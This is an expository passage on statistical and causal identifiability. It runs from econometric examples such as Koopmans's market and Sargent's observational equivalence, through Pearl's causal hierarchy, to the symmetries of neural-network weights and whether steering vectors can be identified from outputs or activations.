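A model's parameters can be bounded in this way or replaced with new ones. *Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models* (2007) contrasts the two approaches and associates the first with the economist Charles Manski. For the tank, one can replace a and b with their difference, which is identifiable, and their sum, which is not, and then study only the difference. Bounds are more useful when the original parameter matters, as with the effect of a policy. For example, if neither flow can be negative, an average reading of −2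 implies that water drains from the tank at 2 litres an hour or more.

### Weak identification

A parameter can be identifiable but hard to estimate from a sample of ordinary size, because the case is close to one in which the parameter is not identifiable. In the fertilizer example, one plot in a thousand with a kilogram of nitrogen and no phosphate was enough to make both coefficients identifiable. If all the other plots get one kilogram of nitrogen and two of phosphate, the eigenvalues of E[xxᵀ] are about 5 and 0.0008. With n plots and noise variance σ², the variance of the estimate is about σ²/n for β₁ + 2β₂ but about 1,000σ²/n for β₁, because only the rare plots separate the effect of nitrogen from that of phosphate.

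In Koopmans's market, rainfall made the demand curve identifiable because it shifted supply but not demand. The slope of demand is the effect of rainfall on quantity divided by its effect on price. Suppose the true slope is −1 and an extra unit of rain lowers the price by 0.5 and raises the quantity by 0.5. Overestimating the effect on quantity by 0.01 then gives an estimated slope of −1.02. If the true effects are only −0.01 and 0.01, the same error gives an estimate of −2. If rainfall has no effect on price or quantity, the ratio is 0/0 and does not determine the slope.

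Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument, and a weak instrument can give misleading results even in a large sample. Dufour and Hsiao describe Angrist and Krueger's study of how schooling affects earnings, which had 329,000 observations. Bound, Jaeger and Baker replaced the study's instruments with randomly generated numbers and got very similar estimates and standard errors. Random numbers carry no information about schooling, so the standard errors could not reliably show how much information the original instruments carried. Dufour and Hsiao consider weak identification as damaging in practice as outright failure of identification, and in one respect more treacherous, because the usual large-sample formulas may still be valid in the limit but be very poor approximations for the sample at hand.

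### Identifiable but not estimable

Weak identification depends on the sample size, and enough data will eventually overcome it. *What can be estimated?* (Maclaren and Nicholson, 2019) describes a problem that arises even in the limit of infinite data. Identifiability assumes that we have the exact distribution, but we never do, so a small error in the distribution should cause only a small error in the quantity. Maclaren and Nicholson call a quantity estimable if it is identifiable and depends continuously enough on the distribution. They object to a common practice in causal inference of treating "identifiable" and "can be estimated from data" as synonyms.

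One of their examples is a probability density. The density is the slope of the cumulative distribution function F(y), the probability that an observation is at most y, so F determines the density. If F(y) = y between 0 and 1, the density is 1 throughout. Adding δ sin(y/δ) to F, with δ = 1/(200π), changes F by at most δ, about 0.0016, but the density becomes 1 + cos(y/δ), which swings between 0 and 2 a hundred times. Choosing δ = 1/(2πn) with a whole number n larger than 100 brings F closer to the original, while the density still swings between 0 and 2. The density is identifiable, but without some limit on how rapidly it can vary, a very accurate estimate of F does not guarantee even a rough estimate of the density.

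They also describe the mean as essentially inestimable if the distribution can be anything. Replacing one observation in a thousand with the value one million can move the mean from 0 to 1,000 while barely changing the distribution. The average of a growing sample still converges to the mean whenever the mean exists, but the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so no sample size guarantees a given accuracy for every distribution. The difficulty goes away if all observations are known to lie between 0 and 1, because changing a thousandth of the distribution then moves the mean by at most 0.001.

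Whether a quantity is estimable therefore depends on which distributions one excludes and on how strong a form of continuity one requires. Maclaren and Nicholson call their definition semi-formal and leave the required form of continuity open. In the model with mean θ³, the cube root recovers θ from the mean, and it is continuous but infinitely steep at zero. So θ is estimable there if continuity is enough, but not if the slope must also be bounded. Even in the first case, the error shrinks very slowly. In linear problems with finitely many parameters, identifiability implies continuity, but the estimate can still magnify errors enough to be useless in practice.

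### What a prior adds

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution over the parameters, the prior, and updates it with the data to obtain the posterior. If the prior is proper, the posterior is too, so the analysis gives an answer even when the parameters are not identifiable.

Suppose the prior for the tank makes a and b independent and normal, each with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Their sum and difference are then also independent. Unlimited readings show that a − b is −2 but leave the distribution of a + b unchanged, centred on 10. The posterior for a is therefore centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 0.71, and further readings cannot narrow it. Someone whose prior centred both flows on 20 would conclude from the same readings that a is about 19.

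Dufour and Hsiao write that a parameter must be identified for its posterior to differ from its prior. This holds for a + b in the example but not for a, which is unidentified but whose standard deviation still fell from 1 to 0.71 because a and a − b are correlated under the prior. A posterior narrower than the prior is therefore no evidence that a parameter is identifiable. A better check is whether the posterior keeps narrowing as data accumulate and whether people with different priors come to agree.

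### No difference, or a difference too small to detect

Two candidates may give exactly the same distribution, or distributions too similar for the available data to separate. A claim that the distributions are identical is structural. It follows from the model and the regime and needs a proof, and if it is true, no amount of data from that regime will separate the candidates. A claim that the difference is too small to detect is practical, and depends on the sample size, the noise and the precision of the instruments. If two normal distributions with variance 1 have means that differ by 0.01, 100 readings will almost never distinguish them, but 160,000 usually will, because their average is typically off by only 0.0025.

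An experiment that finds no difference supports the practical claim at the precision of the experiment, but does not establish the structural one. The same caution applies to an information matrix estimated from data, because a small estimated eigenvalue may come from a true value of zero plus sampling error, or from a true value that is small but not zero. Pacini warns that simply comparing the smallest estimated eigenvalue with zero does not control how often one wrongly rejects the hypothesis that the matrix is singular, and proposes a test, based on simulated data, that does control this.

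For a language model, practical identifiability can also depend on which outputs one records. Suppose one steering vector raises the probability of a certain next token to 0.510 and another raises it to 0.511. Anyone who can read the probabilities can distinguish the vectors with a single prompt. Someone who sees only the generated tokens would need millions of samples to distinguish them confidently, even though the vectors are not observationally equivalent in either case.

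## Observational equivalence relative to what can be observed

Two candidates are observationally equivalent if they give the same distribution to everything that one observes. This is an equivalence relation because equality of distributions is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it divides the candidates into classes, with each candidate in exactly one. With unlimited data, one can determine which class contains the true candidate, but not which member of the class it is. For the tank, each class is a line of pairs (a, b) with the same difference, together with one value of σ².

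Being too similar to tell apart in practice is not an equivalence relation, because it is not transitive. A sample may be too small to distinguish means that differ by 0.01 but large enough to distinguish 0 from 1, which are a hundred such steps apart. This is one reason to reserve the term "observationally equivalent" for exact equality.

### The universe, the observation map and the estimand

The equivalence classes depend on what one observes. Basse and Bojinov make this explicit with an observation map λ. They define λ and the estimand g on the set of all candidates, which they call the statistical universe. Two candidates S and S′ are equivalent when λ(S) = λ(S′).

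Let ℓ be what the data reveal. The estimand is identifiable at ℓ if g has the same value for every S with λ(S) = ℓ. It is identifiable everywhere if this holds for every possible ℓ, in which case g is constant on each equivalence class.

An estimand can be identifiable at some observations and not at others. In the town where 60% of adults own a car and 70% own a bicycle, the share who own both could be anything from 30% to 60%. If the first survey had found that every adult owns a car, the share who own both would have to be 70%.

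The observation map does not have to return a probability distribution. Basse and Bojinov also apply their scheme to a finite group of people, some of whom receive a treatment. Suppose Ann takes a drug and recovers, while Bob does not take it and stays ill. A candidate specifies what would happen to each of them with and without the drug, and the observation map returns only what did happen. Four candidates fit these observations, because Ann might or might not have recovered without the drug, and Bob might or might not have recovered with it. The average effect of the drug is 0, ½ or 1, depending on the candidate. Similarly, if a language model always gives the same logits for the same prompt, λ can return the function from prompts to logits.

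In this scheme, one can make an estimand identifiable either by adding an assumption or by observing something else. An assumption removes candidates from the universe. For the tank, assuming b = 3a leaves one point on each line of equivalent pairs. Observing something else changes λ but not the universe. A regime states what one observes and under which conditions, so it is a choice of observation map. Reading the tank's gauge with the drain open gives one map, λ₁. Reading it both with the drain open and with the drain plugged gives another, λ₂, which also returns a second distribution, with mean a.

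### Observing more can only split classes

Suppose what can be observed under regime 2 determines what can be observed under regime 1. Then there is a function h such that λ₁(S) = h(λ₂(S)) for every candidate S. For the tank, h discards the readings taken with the drain plugged.

If S and S′ are equivalent in regime 2, then λ₂(S) = λ₂(S′). Applying h to both sides gives λ₁(S) = λ₁(S′), so S and S′ are also equivalent in regime 1. Each class of regime 2 therefore lies inside a single class of regime 1. Moving from regime 1 to regime 2 may split classes but never merges them. Any estimand identifiable in regime 1 is also identifiable in regime 2, because a function that is constant on a class is constant on every part of it.

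The result does not guarantee that a class will split. A second gauge that measures the same hourly change adds no information about a or b, however accurate it is. Even if a class does split, the estimand is still not identifiable if the smaller classes contain candidates with different values of it.

The result also does not apply when new observations replace the old ones. Someone who reads the gauge only with the drain plugged learns a but nothing about b. The pairs (1, 3) and (1, 5) are equivalent under that condition, although readings with the drain open would distinguish them.

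The universe also has to stay the same. If the plug leaks at an unknown rate c, the second set of readings has mean a − c. A candidate must then include a value for c as well as a and b, and the two sets of readings together no longer determine a. Adding the second set still cannot merge any classes of this larger universe, but a researcher who forgot about the leak would wrongly conclude that a was identifiable.

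### Supply and demand at a fixed price

In an example market, demand is q = 10 − p + u and supply is q = 2 + p + v, where u and v are unrecorded random shifts with mean zero. In each period, the price p settles where the quantity demanded equals the quantity supplied. Solving the two equations gives p = 4 + (u − v)/2 and q = 6 + (u + v)/2.

A second account keeps the supply equation but replaces the demand equation with q = 6 + (u + v)/2, according to which buyers ignore the price. Like the mixtures of Koopmans's prankster, the new equation combines the old ones. It is half the old demand equation plus half the supply equation, and the price cancels out. The new pair of equations gives the same p and q as before for every u and v. The distribution of market data is therefore the same, and the two accounts are observationally equivalent in a regime that records only market prices and quantities.

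Dufour and Hsiao give the general argument for a system of linear equations, By + Γx = u, where y lists the outcomes (here p and q), x lists the inputs, including a constant, and u lists the shifts. The solution is y = −B⁻¹Γx + B⁻¹u. Multiplying the system by an invertible matrix D mixes the equations, but D cancels from the solution because (DB)⁻¹DΓ = B⁻¹Γ and (DB)⁻¹Du = B⁻¹u. In the market above, D has rows (½, ½) and (0, 1). If the model allows any correlation between the shifts, any two different lines through the point with price 4 and quantity 6 fit the market data, one as demand and the other as supply.

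If u and v are independent, the new demand shift (u + v)/2 is correlated with the supply shift v. An economist who knew that the shifts were independent could therefore rule out the replacement, but demand would still not be identifiable. If u and v are independent and normal with variance 1, the market data also fit a demand of q = 14 − 2p and a supply of q = 4 + p/2, with shifts (3u − v)/2 and (u + 3v)/4, which are also independent of each other.

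As in Koopmans's market, fixing the price distinguishes the two accounts. If the government sets a price of 3 and records how much buyers try to order, orders average 7 under the original equation and 6 under the replacement. A price of 4 would be less informative, because orders would average 6 under both and only their spread could differ.

The result also depends on what the government records. At a price of 3, sellers offer only 5 units on average, so some buyers go without. If u and v always lie between −1 and 1, sales equal 5 + v under both accounts. A government that fixed the price but recorded only sales could not tell the two accounts apart.

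Each added observation narrows the set of lines that fit, as the following table shows for unrestricted shifts.

| What one records | Demand lines that fit | Supply lines that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Market prices and quantities | Any line through price 4, quantity 6 | Any other line through that point |
| The same, plus orders at a fixed price of 3 | Only q = 10 − p | Any other line through that point |
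| The same, plus the quantity offered at a fixed price of 3 | Only q = 10 − p | Only q = 2 + p |

All this assumes that fixing the price leaves the demand equation unchanged. If buyers expected the low price to be temporary and stocked up, their orders would show how they respond to a temporary price ceiling, not to an ordinary price of 3.

### Theories that agree under one policy

Whether an equation stays the same under a new policy became a central question in macroeconomics in the 1970s. According to the natural rate hypothesis, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment. A broader version extends this to other variables, such as the money supply. If people also have rational expectations, meaning that they make the best forecasts their information allows, a central bank cannot steady the economy by following a predictable rule, whereas under rival theories it can.

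Robert Solow and James Tobin proposed a test of the natural rate hypothesis in 1967. In a simplified version, unemployment equals β₁ times unexpected inflation plus β₂ times expected inflation, plus noise, and the hypothesis is that β₂ = 0. Nobody records expectations, so suppose expected inflation is w times last year's inflation. Unemployment is then β₁ times this year's inflation plus (β₂ − β₁)w times last year's, plus noise. The data determine β₁ and the product (β₂ − β₁)w, but not β₂ or w. In this version, Solow and Tobin's solution amounts to setting w = 1, on the grounds that people would eventually notice a permanent rise in inflation.

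Sargent, in *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*, objected that w = 1 is wrong if inflation tends to die away. Suppose people can expect only 30% of last year's inflation to persist, so that w = 0.3. If the data give β₁ = −1 and a coefficient of 0.3 on last year's inflation, then β₂ = 0, as the natural rate hypothesis requires. An economist who assumed w = 1 would instead infer β₂ = −0.7 from the same data and wrongly reject the hypothesis.

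Estimating how people forecast from the actual course of inflation avoids this mistake, but a more basic problem remains. Sargent (1976), in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, proved that under general conditions each kind of theory has a version that fits the data from a single policy rule equally well. A small example shows why. Let yₜ be output in period t, measured relative to its trend, and let mₜ be the money supply, also relative to trend. The central bank follows the rule mₜ = −0.3yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where εₜ is unpredictable. Suppose that output follows

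yₜ = mₜ + 0.8yₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

Here all money matters, whether or not people expected it. But people who know the rule expect mₜ to be −0.3yₜ₋₁, so the unexpected part of the money supply is εₜ = mₜ + 0.3yₜ₋₁. Substituting this into the equation gives

yₜ = εₜ + 0.5yₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

Now only unexpected money matters. The two equations have the same errors uₜ, so no data generated under this rule could distinguish them.

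They nevertheless imply different advice. If the first equation holds under every rule, the bank can set mₜ = −0.8yₜ₋₁, which cancels the effect of past output and leaves only the noise uₜ. If the second equation holds under every rule, any fully predictable rule makes εₜ zero, and output follows yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + uₜ. The variance of output is then a third higher than the bank would expect from the first equation.

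Economists call a rule of this kind a policy regime. Here, data from two policy regimes count as a richer observation regime than data from one. A candidate must specify which equation still holds when the rule changes, because otherwise it makes no prediction about the second policy regime. The two candidates in the example are equivalent under the original rule but not under both rules.

The obvious test is therefore to find a change in policy and see which equation remains stable across it. Neftci and Sargent (1978) did this in *A little bit of evidence on the natural rate hypothesis from the U.S.* According to Sargent's account, quarterly data on money and output in the postwar United States showed a change in the money rule in 1965, and they tested each equation for stability across that change. The significance level, which is the probability of a discrepancy at least as large if the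 equation were stable, was 0.002 for the equation with all money and 0.062 for the one with only unexpected money. For monthly data from 1919–1940, with a change in policy after 1929, the levels were 0.008 and 0.076.

At the usual threshold of 0.05, these results reject the stability of the first equation but not of the second. But the second passes only narrowly, and a failure to reject stability does not prove it. Perhaps neither equation holds under every policy. Things other than monetary policy changed after 1929 and 1965, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment in which only the rule changes. Sargent called the evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular".

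### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that separates observing a value from setting it. P(y | x) is the distribution of y among cases where x occurs, and P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of y if someone sets x from outside. *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2010) explains that a controlled experiment with randomized x measures P(y | do(x)). Pearl argues that we cannot tell from a distribution alone how it would change if external conditions changed.

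In the market with independent normal shifts of variance 1, the recorded price and quantity are independent, so the average quantity is 6 in periods when the price happens to be 3. But if the government sets the price to 3, buyers order 7 units on average. The replacement demand equation, which gives an average of 6 at every price, correctly predicts the average quantity when a price of 3 is observed, but not when the government sets that price.

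*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines such interventions in general using structural causal models. A structural causal model has background variables with a given probability distribution, and a function for each remaining variable that computes its value from background variables and other variables in the model. Setting a variable means replacing its function with a constant and leaving the other functions unchanged.

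In one example, a player rolls two dice and sees only their sum X and their difference Y. The difference is zero with probability 1/6. If the player sees a sum of 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is zero. But if someone overwrites the displayed sum with a 2, the dice don't change, and the probability of a zero difference is still 1/6.

Pearl and Bareinboim's definition of an identifiable causal query, which Maclaren and Nicholson quote, has the same form as the definitions above. A query Q is identifiable under assumptions A if, for any two fully specified models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy A, P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂). Here P(M) is the distribution of the observed variables under model M, not the probability that M is true. In Basse and Bojinov's terms, the universe is the set of models satisfying A, the observation map is P and the estimand is Q.

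Under suitable assumptions, one can identify the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, describes a case in which x affects y, and a recorded variable z is the only thing that affects both. The answer is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

For example, suppose half of all patients are severely ill and the other half mildly ill. Among the severely ill, 80% take a drug, and the recovery rate is 50% with it and 40% without it. Among the mildly ill, 20% take the drug, and the recovery rate is 90% with it and 80% without it. Overall, 58% of those who take the drug recover, compared with 72% of those who do not, because most people who take it are severely ill. The formula instead weights each group's recovery rate by the group's share of all patients. If everyone took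 the drug, ½ × 50% + ½ × 90% = 70% would recover, and if nobody did, ½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60% would.

This answer depends on the assumption that severity is the only common influence on taking the drug and recovering. We would see the same figures with a useless drug if, within each group, people who were going to recover anyway were more likely to take it. As Pearl points out, data on these three variables could not refute the assumption, no matter how many patients they covered.

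Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Association covers what to expect after seeing x, and intervention covers what would happen if one did x. Counterfactuals cover what would have happened in a particular case if x had been different, for example whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. Pearl writes P(y_x | x′, y′) for the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred.

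Pearl states that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, and *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) repeats the rule. The drug example is consistent with this rule, even though its only data were observational, because the assumption about severity is information about causes. The data alone would not have been enough to answer the question about an intervention.

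The levels fit the scheme of nested observation maps. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) starts from a model's full counterfactual distribution, which gives joint probabilities for the results of different interventions on the same case. Keeping only the separate distribution for each intervention gives the second level, and keeping only the one for the empty intervention, which sets no variables, gives the first. Each level is a function of the one above, so moving up can split equivalence classes but cannot merge them. Actual data often lie between two levels. For instance, combining market records with orders at one fixed price adds only one of the many interventions that the second level covers.

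Ibeling and Icard show that, without assumptions, observational data never determine the results of all interventions. They also construct two models that agree on every intervention but differ on a counterfactual. In medical terms, the first model might describe a population in which half the patients recover with or without a drug and the other half never recover. In the second, a quarter always recover, a quarter never do, a quarter recover only with the drug and a quarter only without it. Nobody takes the drug unless an experimenter gives it to them. In both models, half the patients recover whether everyone gets the drug or nobody does.

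No trial can distinguish these two models, because it cannot both give a patient the drug and withhold it. Yet the drug makes no difference to anyone in the first model and changes the outcome for half the patients in the second. The share of patients who recover only with the drug is zero in the first model and a quarter in the second. The two recovery rates alone imply only that this share is between zero and a half, by the same bounds that applied to car and bicycle owners.

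Cases like this are typical. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, data at one level do not determine everything at the next. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume, in the sense used earlier for generic identification. Ibeling and Icard proved a related result using a different notion of a negligible set. They conclude that no statistical test, even with unlimited experiments of every kind, could verify an assumption that would allow arbitrary counterfactual inferences from experiments.

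Models with no randomness are an exception because each intervention has only one possible result, so knowing each result separately is enough to know them all jointly. Computing a neural network's logits is nearly deterministic. A researcher can run the network on the same prompt with and without a vector added to an activation and compare the logits, whereas a medical trial cannot make this kind of comparison for a single patient.

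Prompts are also simpler than prices in one respect, because the prompt is the root variable, meaning it has no causes inside the model. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) shows that, for language models, the distributions at all three levels have the same form if one conditions only on the root variable. The questions still differ in meaning, since one is about what happened and another about what might have happened. The restriction matters for work on activations, which do have causes inside the model. If two entries of an activation always rise together on ordinary prompts, recording them does not show what would happen if a researcher raised only one, just as the farmer's ready-made mix did not show the effect of nitrogen alone.

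### The intervention as a tool and as the unknown

In the market example, the economist knew the price was 3 and wanted to learn the demand equation. The intervention was a known part of the regime. In other problems, the intervention itself is unknown. Suppose the average reading of the tank's gauge rises from −2 to −1 overnight. Someone may have increased the inflow by one litre an hour or narrowed the drain by the same amount. These two candidate interventions are equivalent in a regime that records only the gauge.

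Neftci and Sargent's study involved both kinds of problem. They first had to infer from the data that the money rule had changed in 1965, so the intervention was an unknown. They then used the change to test which equation for output was stable, which made the intervention part of the regime.

A steering vector can also have either role. In the toy network with two-number activations, let the difference between the two logits be c₁h₁ + c₂h₂, where c₁ and c₂ describe how the later layers use the activation. Adding a vector (v₁, v₂) to the activation changes this difference by c₁v₁ + c₂v₂.

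Suppose first that the researcher chooses the vector and wants to learn c₁ and c₂. Adding (−1, 0) changes the difference by −c₁, and adding (0, 1) changes it by c₂, so these two interventions determine both coefficients. If both changes are −1, for example, then c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −1. Without the interventions, someone who had seen only prompts for which h₂ = 0 would have no information about c₂.

Now suppose the researcher knows that c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −1, and wants to learn which vector somebody else added. If the output changes by −1, the researcher can conclude only that v₁ − v₂ = −1. The vectors (−1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit, and so do infinitely many others. Trying more prompts does not help, because the change is the same for every starting activation. Recording the activation before and after the addition would reveal the vector, so it is identifiable with white-box access (to activations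 as well as outputs) but not with black-box access (to outputs only).

Because (−1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect, an unknown vector is not identifiable from the outputs. When the vectors are known, their equal effect is instead a finding about the network's later layers, which respond only to the difference h₁ − h₂. If both the vector and the coefficients are unknown, there is a further ambiguity, because doubling v₁ and v₂ while halving c₁ and c₂ does not alter the measured change.

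## Network weights that compute the same function

Here the unknown θ is a neural network's weights and biases, and the observations are its outputs for every possible input. Two settings of θ are equivalent when they compute the same function. Almost every setting has many equivalents, so θ is not identifiable. Mathematicians have instead asked whether the function determines θ up to a few well-understood changes, called symmetries.

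### Permuting, rescaling and flipping

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit computes σ(w·x + b), where w is the vector of its incoming weights, b is its bias and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The output is a constant plus the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. Swapping two units along with their weights and biases only reorders this sum, so the network computes the same function for any σ. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) gives the number of orderings for a layer of 128 units as 128!, or about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵.

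Other symmetries depend on σ. The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, does not have this scaling symmetry. But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, 2·tanh(3x + 1) and −2·tanh(−3x − 1) are the same function.

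Permutations and sign flips usually move the weights to a distant point, so the weights of a tanh network can still be locally identifiable, like the two failure rates of the light bulbs. Rescaling moves the weights of a ReLU network along a curve, and the change is small when c is close to 1, so these weights are not even locally identifiable.

Each hidden ReLU unit adds one direction in which the weights can move without changing the function. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, some settings of the weights have no other such directions. For example, a network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output has 241 parameters, and small changes to them can alter its function in up to 241 − 20 = 221 independent ways.

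### Theorems for tanh networks

If a network is larger than its function requires, further choices of weights can compute the same function. A unit whose outgoing weight is 0 can have any incoming weights without changing the function. If two units have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function.

Sussmann (1992) excluded such cases by considering only minimal networks, whose function cannot be computed with fewer units. For one hidden layer of tanh units, the function of a minimal network determines its weights up to permutations and sign flips. Fefferman (1994) proved a similar result for tanh networks with many layers, under several conditions on the architecture and the weights. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) describes Fefferman's result as the first identification result for multi-layer networks, and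 fully resolves the tanh case that Fefferman left open.

### Theorems for ReLU networks

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function whose creases provide information about the weights. For example, the one-input network 2·relu(3x − 6) is flat up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. The crease's position gives the ratio of the bias to the incoming weight, and the change in slope gives the product of the incoming and outgoing weights. Neither gives the incoming weight itself, because of the rescaling symmetry. With several inputs, a first-layer unit produces a straight crease, while a deeper unit's crease bends where it crosses one from an earlier layer. Rolnick and Kording (2020) used this geometry to reconstruct a deep network's weights from its outputs.

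A crease does not show on which side of it the unit is active. The functions relu(z) and relu(−z) bend at the same place and by the same amount, and they differ only by a linear function, since relu(z) − relu(−z) = z. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that, with one hidden layer, this identity is the only source of symmetries beyond permutation, rescaling and simplifications such as removing a unit whose outgoing weight is zero. In Ramakrishnan's example, the network

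relu(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + relu(−x₁ − 1) + relu(−x₂ − 1) − 6

computes the same function as

relu(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + relu(x₁ + 1) + relu(x₂ + 1) − 10.

Reversing the sign inside all three units changes their sum by a linear function of the inputs. Here the terms in x₁ and x₂ cancel, leaving a constant that a change in the output bias can offset. If the first unit's weight on x₁ were 1.1 instead of 1, the reversal would leave an extra 0.1x₁. Ramakrishnan also proved that the settings whose only equivalents come from permutation and rescaling are dense, meaning that some lie arbitrarily close to any setting.

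In deep networks, exceptions can fill whole regions of weight space. A second-layer unit whose incoming weights and bias are all negative always outputs zero, because ReLU units in the first layer never output a negative number. Its outgoing weights therefore don't affect the network's function, and this remains true if all the weights change slightly. That unit could be deleted without changing the function, but Grillo and Montúfar also constructed a region of weights that have extra equivalents even though no smaller version of the network computes the same function.

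Grillo and Montúfar's main theorem is that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units has a region of weights for which permutation and rescaling are the only symmetries. Phuong and Lampert (2020) had proved a weaker version for networks whose layers never get wider. The "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, and the theorem does not imply that most weights of a given architecture are identifiable up to permutation and rescaling.

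Even if each pair of consecutive layers in a deep network is identifiable up to the standard symmetries, the whole network may not be. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs examples.

Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, characterized all such coincidences, including those between networks of different depths. For example, relu(1 − relu(1 − x)) has two hidden layers and relu(x) − relu(x − 1) has one, but both return x clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Zhang and Bölcskei translated each network into a formula in a logic whose truth values run from 0 to 1, with "not x" defined as 1 − x and "x or y" as the smaller of 1 and x + y. Apart from degenerate cases, two networks with integer weights compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 if and only if the axioms of this logic turn one formula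 into the other in finitely many steps. Extended sets of axioms cover rational and real weights. The theorem does not show how common these coincidences are.

Deng and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks whose hidden layers have at least two units, the only function-preserving rules that apply to all settings of the weights and vary smoothly with them come from permutation and positive rescaling. Ramakrishnan's reversal does not contradict this, because it works only where the linear terms cancel. It is still unknown which deep architectures have no other equivalents for almost all non-degenerate weights, meaning weights for which small changes can alter the function in as many independent ways as possible.

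### Equivalent networks under intervention

The single-unit ReLU networks 2·relu(3x) and 1·relu(6x) compute the same function because of the rescaling symmetry. At x = 1, the hidden activation is 3 in the first network and 6 in the second, and both output 6. Adding 1 to the hidden activation raises the output to 8 in the first network and to 7 in the second.

The networks are therefore observationally equivalent when the researcher can only record inputs and outputs, but not when the researcher can also add a known amount to the activation. Similarly, Koopmans's true and forged demand curves became distinguishable once a government fixed the price. With one hidden layer, adding 1 to each unit's activation in turn reveals all the outgoing weights, which removes the freedom to rescale them.

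The two networks represent the same internal quantity on different scales, so adding 2 to the activation in the second network has the same effect as adding 1 in the first. Some interventions need no conversion. For example, setting the activation to zero gives an output of 0 in both networks, and doubling the activation doubles both outputs.

The opposite holds for Ramakrishnan's pair. All the outgoing weights are 1 in both networks, so adding the same vector to the hidden activation changes both outputs by the same amount. But at the input (0, 0), the hidden activation is (0, 0, 0) in the first network and (2, 1, 1) in the second. Setting the hidden activation to zero leaves the first network's output at −6 and lowers the second's from −6 to −10. Whether an intervention distinguishes two equivalent networks therefore depends on both the kind of intervention and the networks.

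### Changing the weights and the vector together

Venkatesh and Kurapath generalize the conversion between units in an appendix to their paper on steering vectors. Suppose a layer has activation h and the next layer computes σ(Wh + b). Choose any invertible matrix A, and replace h with Ah, W with WA⁻¹ and the steering vector v with Av. At strength α, the input to σ is then

WA⁻¹(Ah + αAv) + b = W(h + αv) + b,

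which is the same as before. Every later activation is therefore the same too, for all prompts and strengths. In the example with one unit, A is the number 2. It turns relu(3x) into relu(6x), the outgoing weight 2 into 1, and an addition of 1 into an addition of 2.

With more than one unit, the steering vector's direction can change as well as its length. In the toy network whose two logits differ by h₁ − h₂, let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new activation is (h₁ + h₂, h₂), and the new network computes the logit difference as the activation's first entry minus twice its second. The steering vector (0, 1) becomes (1, 1), which lowers the difference by 1 in the new network, just as (0, 1) does in the original. Adding (0, 1) to the new network's activation without converting it would lower the difference by 2. If the original activation is (3, 1), this would reduce the first token's probability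 from 0.88 to 0.50, while the converted vector would reduce it to 0.73.

Multiplying v by A changes its direction only if v is not an eigenvector of A. Venkatesh and Kurapath state, not quite correctly, that v and Av point in different directions whenever A is not a multiple of the identity matrix. The matrix in this example is a counterexample, because it leaves (−1, 0) unchanged. Their conclusion that infinitely many pairs (W, v) give the same outputs still holds, because infinitely many matrices change the direction of any given nonzero v in two or more dimensions.

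Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument treats the pair (W, v) as the unknown, and every equivalent pair involves changing W. As they acknowledge, the result therefore does not provide a second steering vector for a network with frozen weights. In the toy network, if the logit difference remains h₁ − h₂, the converted vector (1, 1) has no effect, whereas (0, 1) lowers the difference by 1. Two vectors can be equivalent in a frozen network only if its later layers respond to both in the same way, which depends on directions to which those layers are insensitive. The pairs are also equivalent only in their outputs, since a researcher who records activations would see h in one network and Ah in the other.

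The argument also requires that the earlier layers can produce Ah. They can if h comes from a linear map, because one can multiply that map's weights and bias by A. If h comes directly from ReLU units, its entries are never negative, but those of Ah may be. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) identifies the invertible matrices A for which a nonlinear function σ satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for some matrix B and every z. For ReLU, A must be a permutation combined with positive rescaling. At the output of a ReLU layer, the general transformation therefore reduces to the standard symmetries.

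Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier. They multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a matrix, froze that layer and all earlier ones, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The classifier lost much less accuracy when the matrix only permuted and rescaled the units than when it was a random rotation.

### Skip connections and normalization

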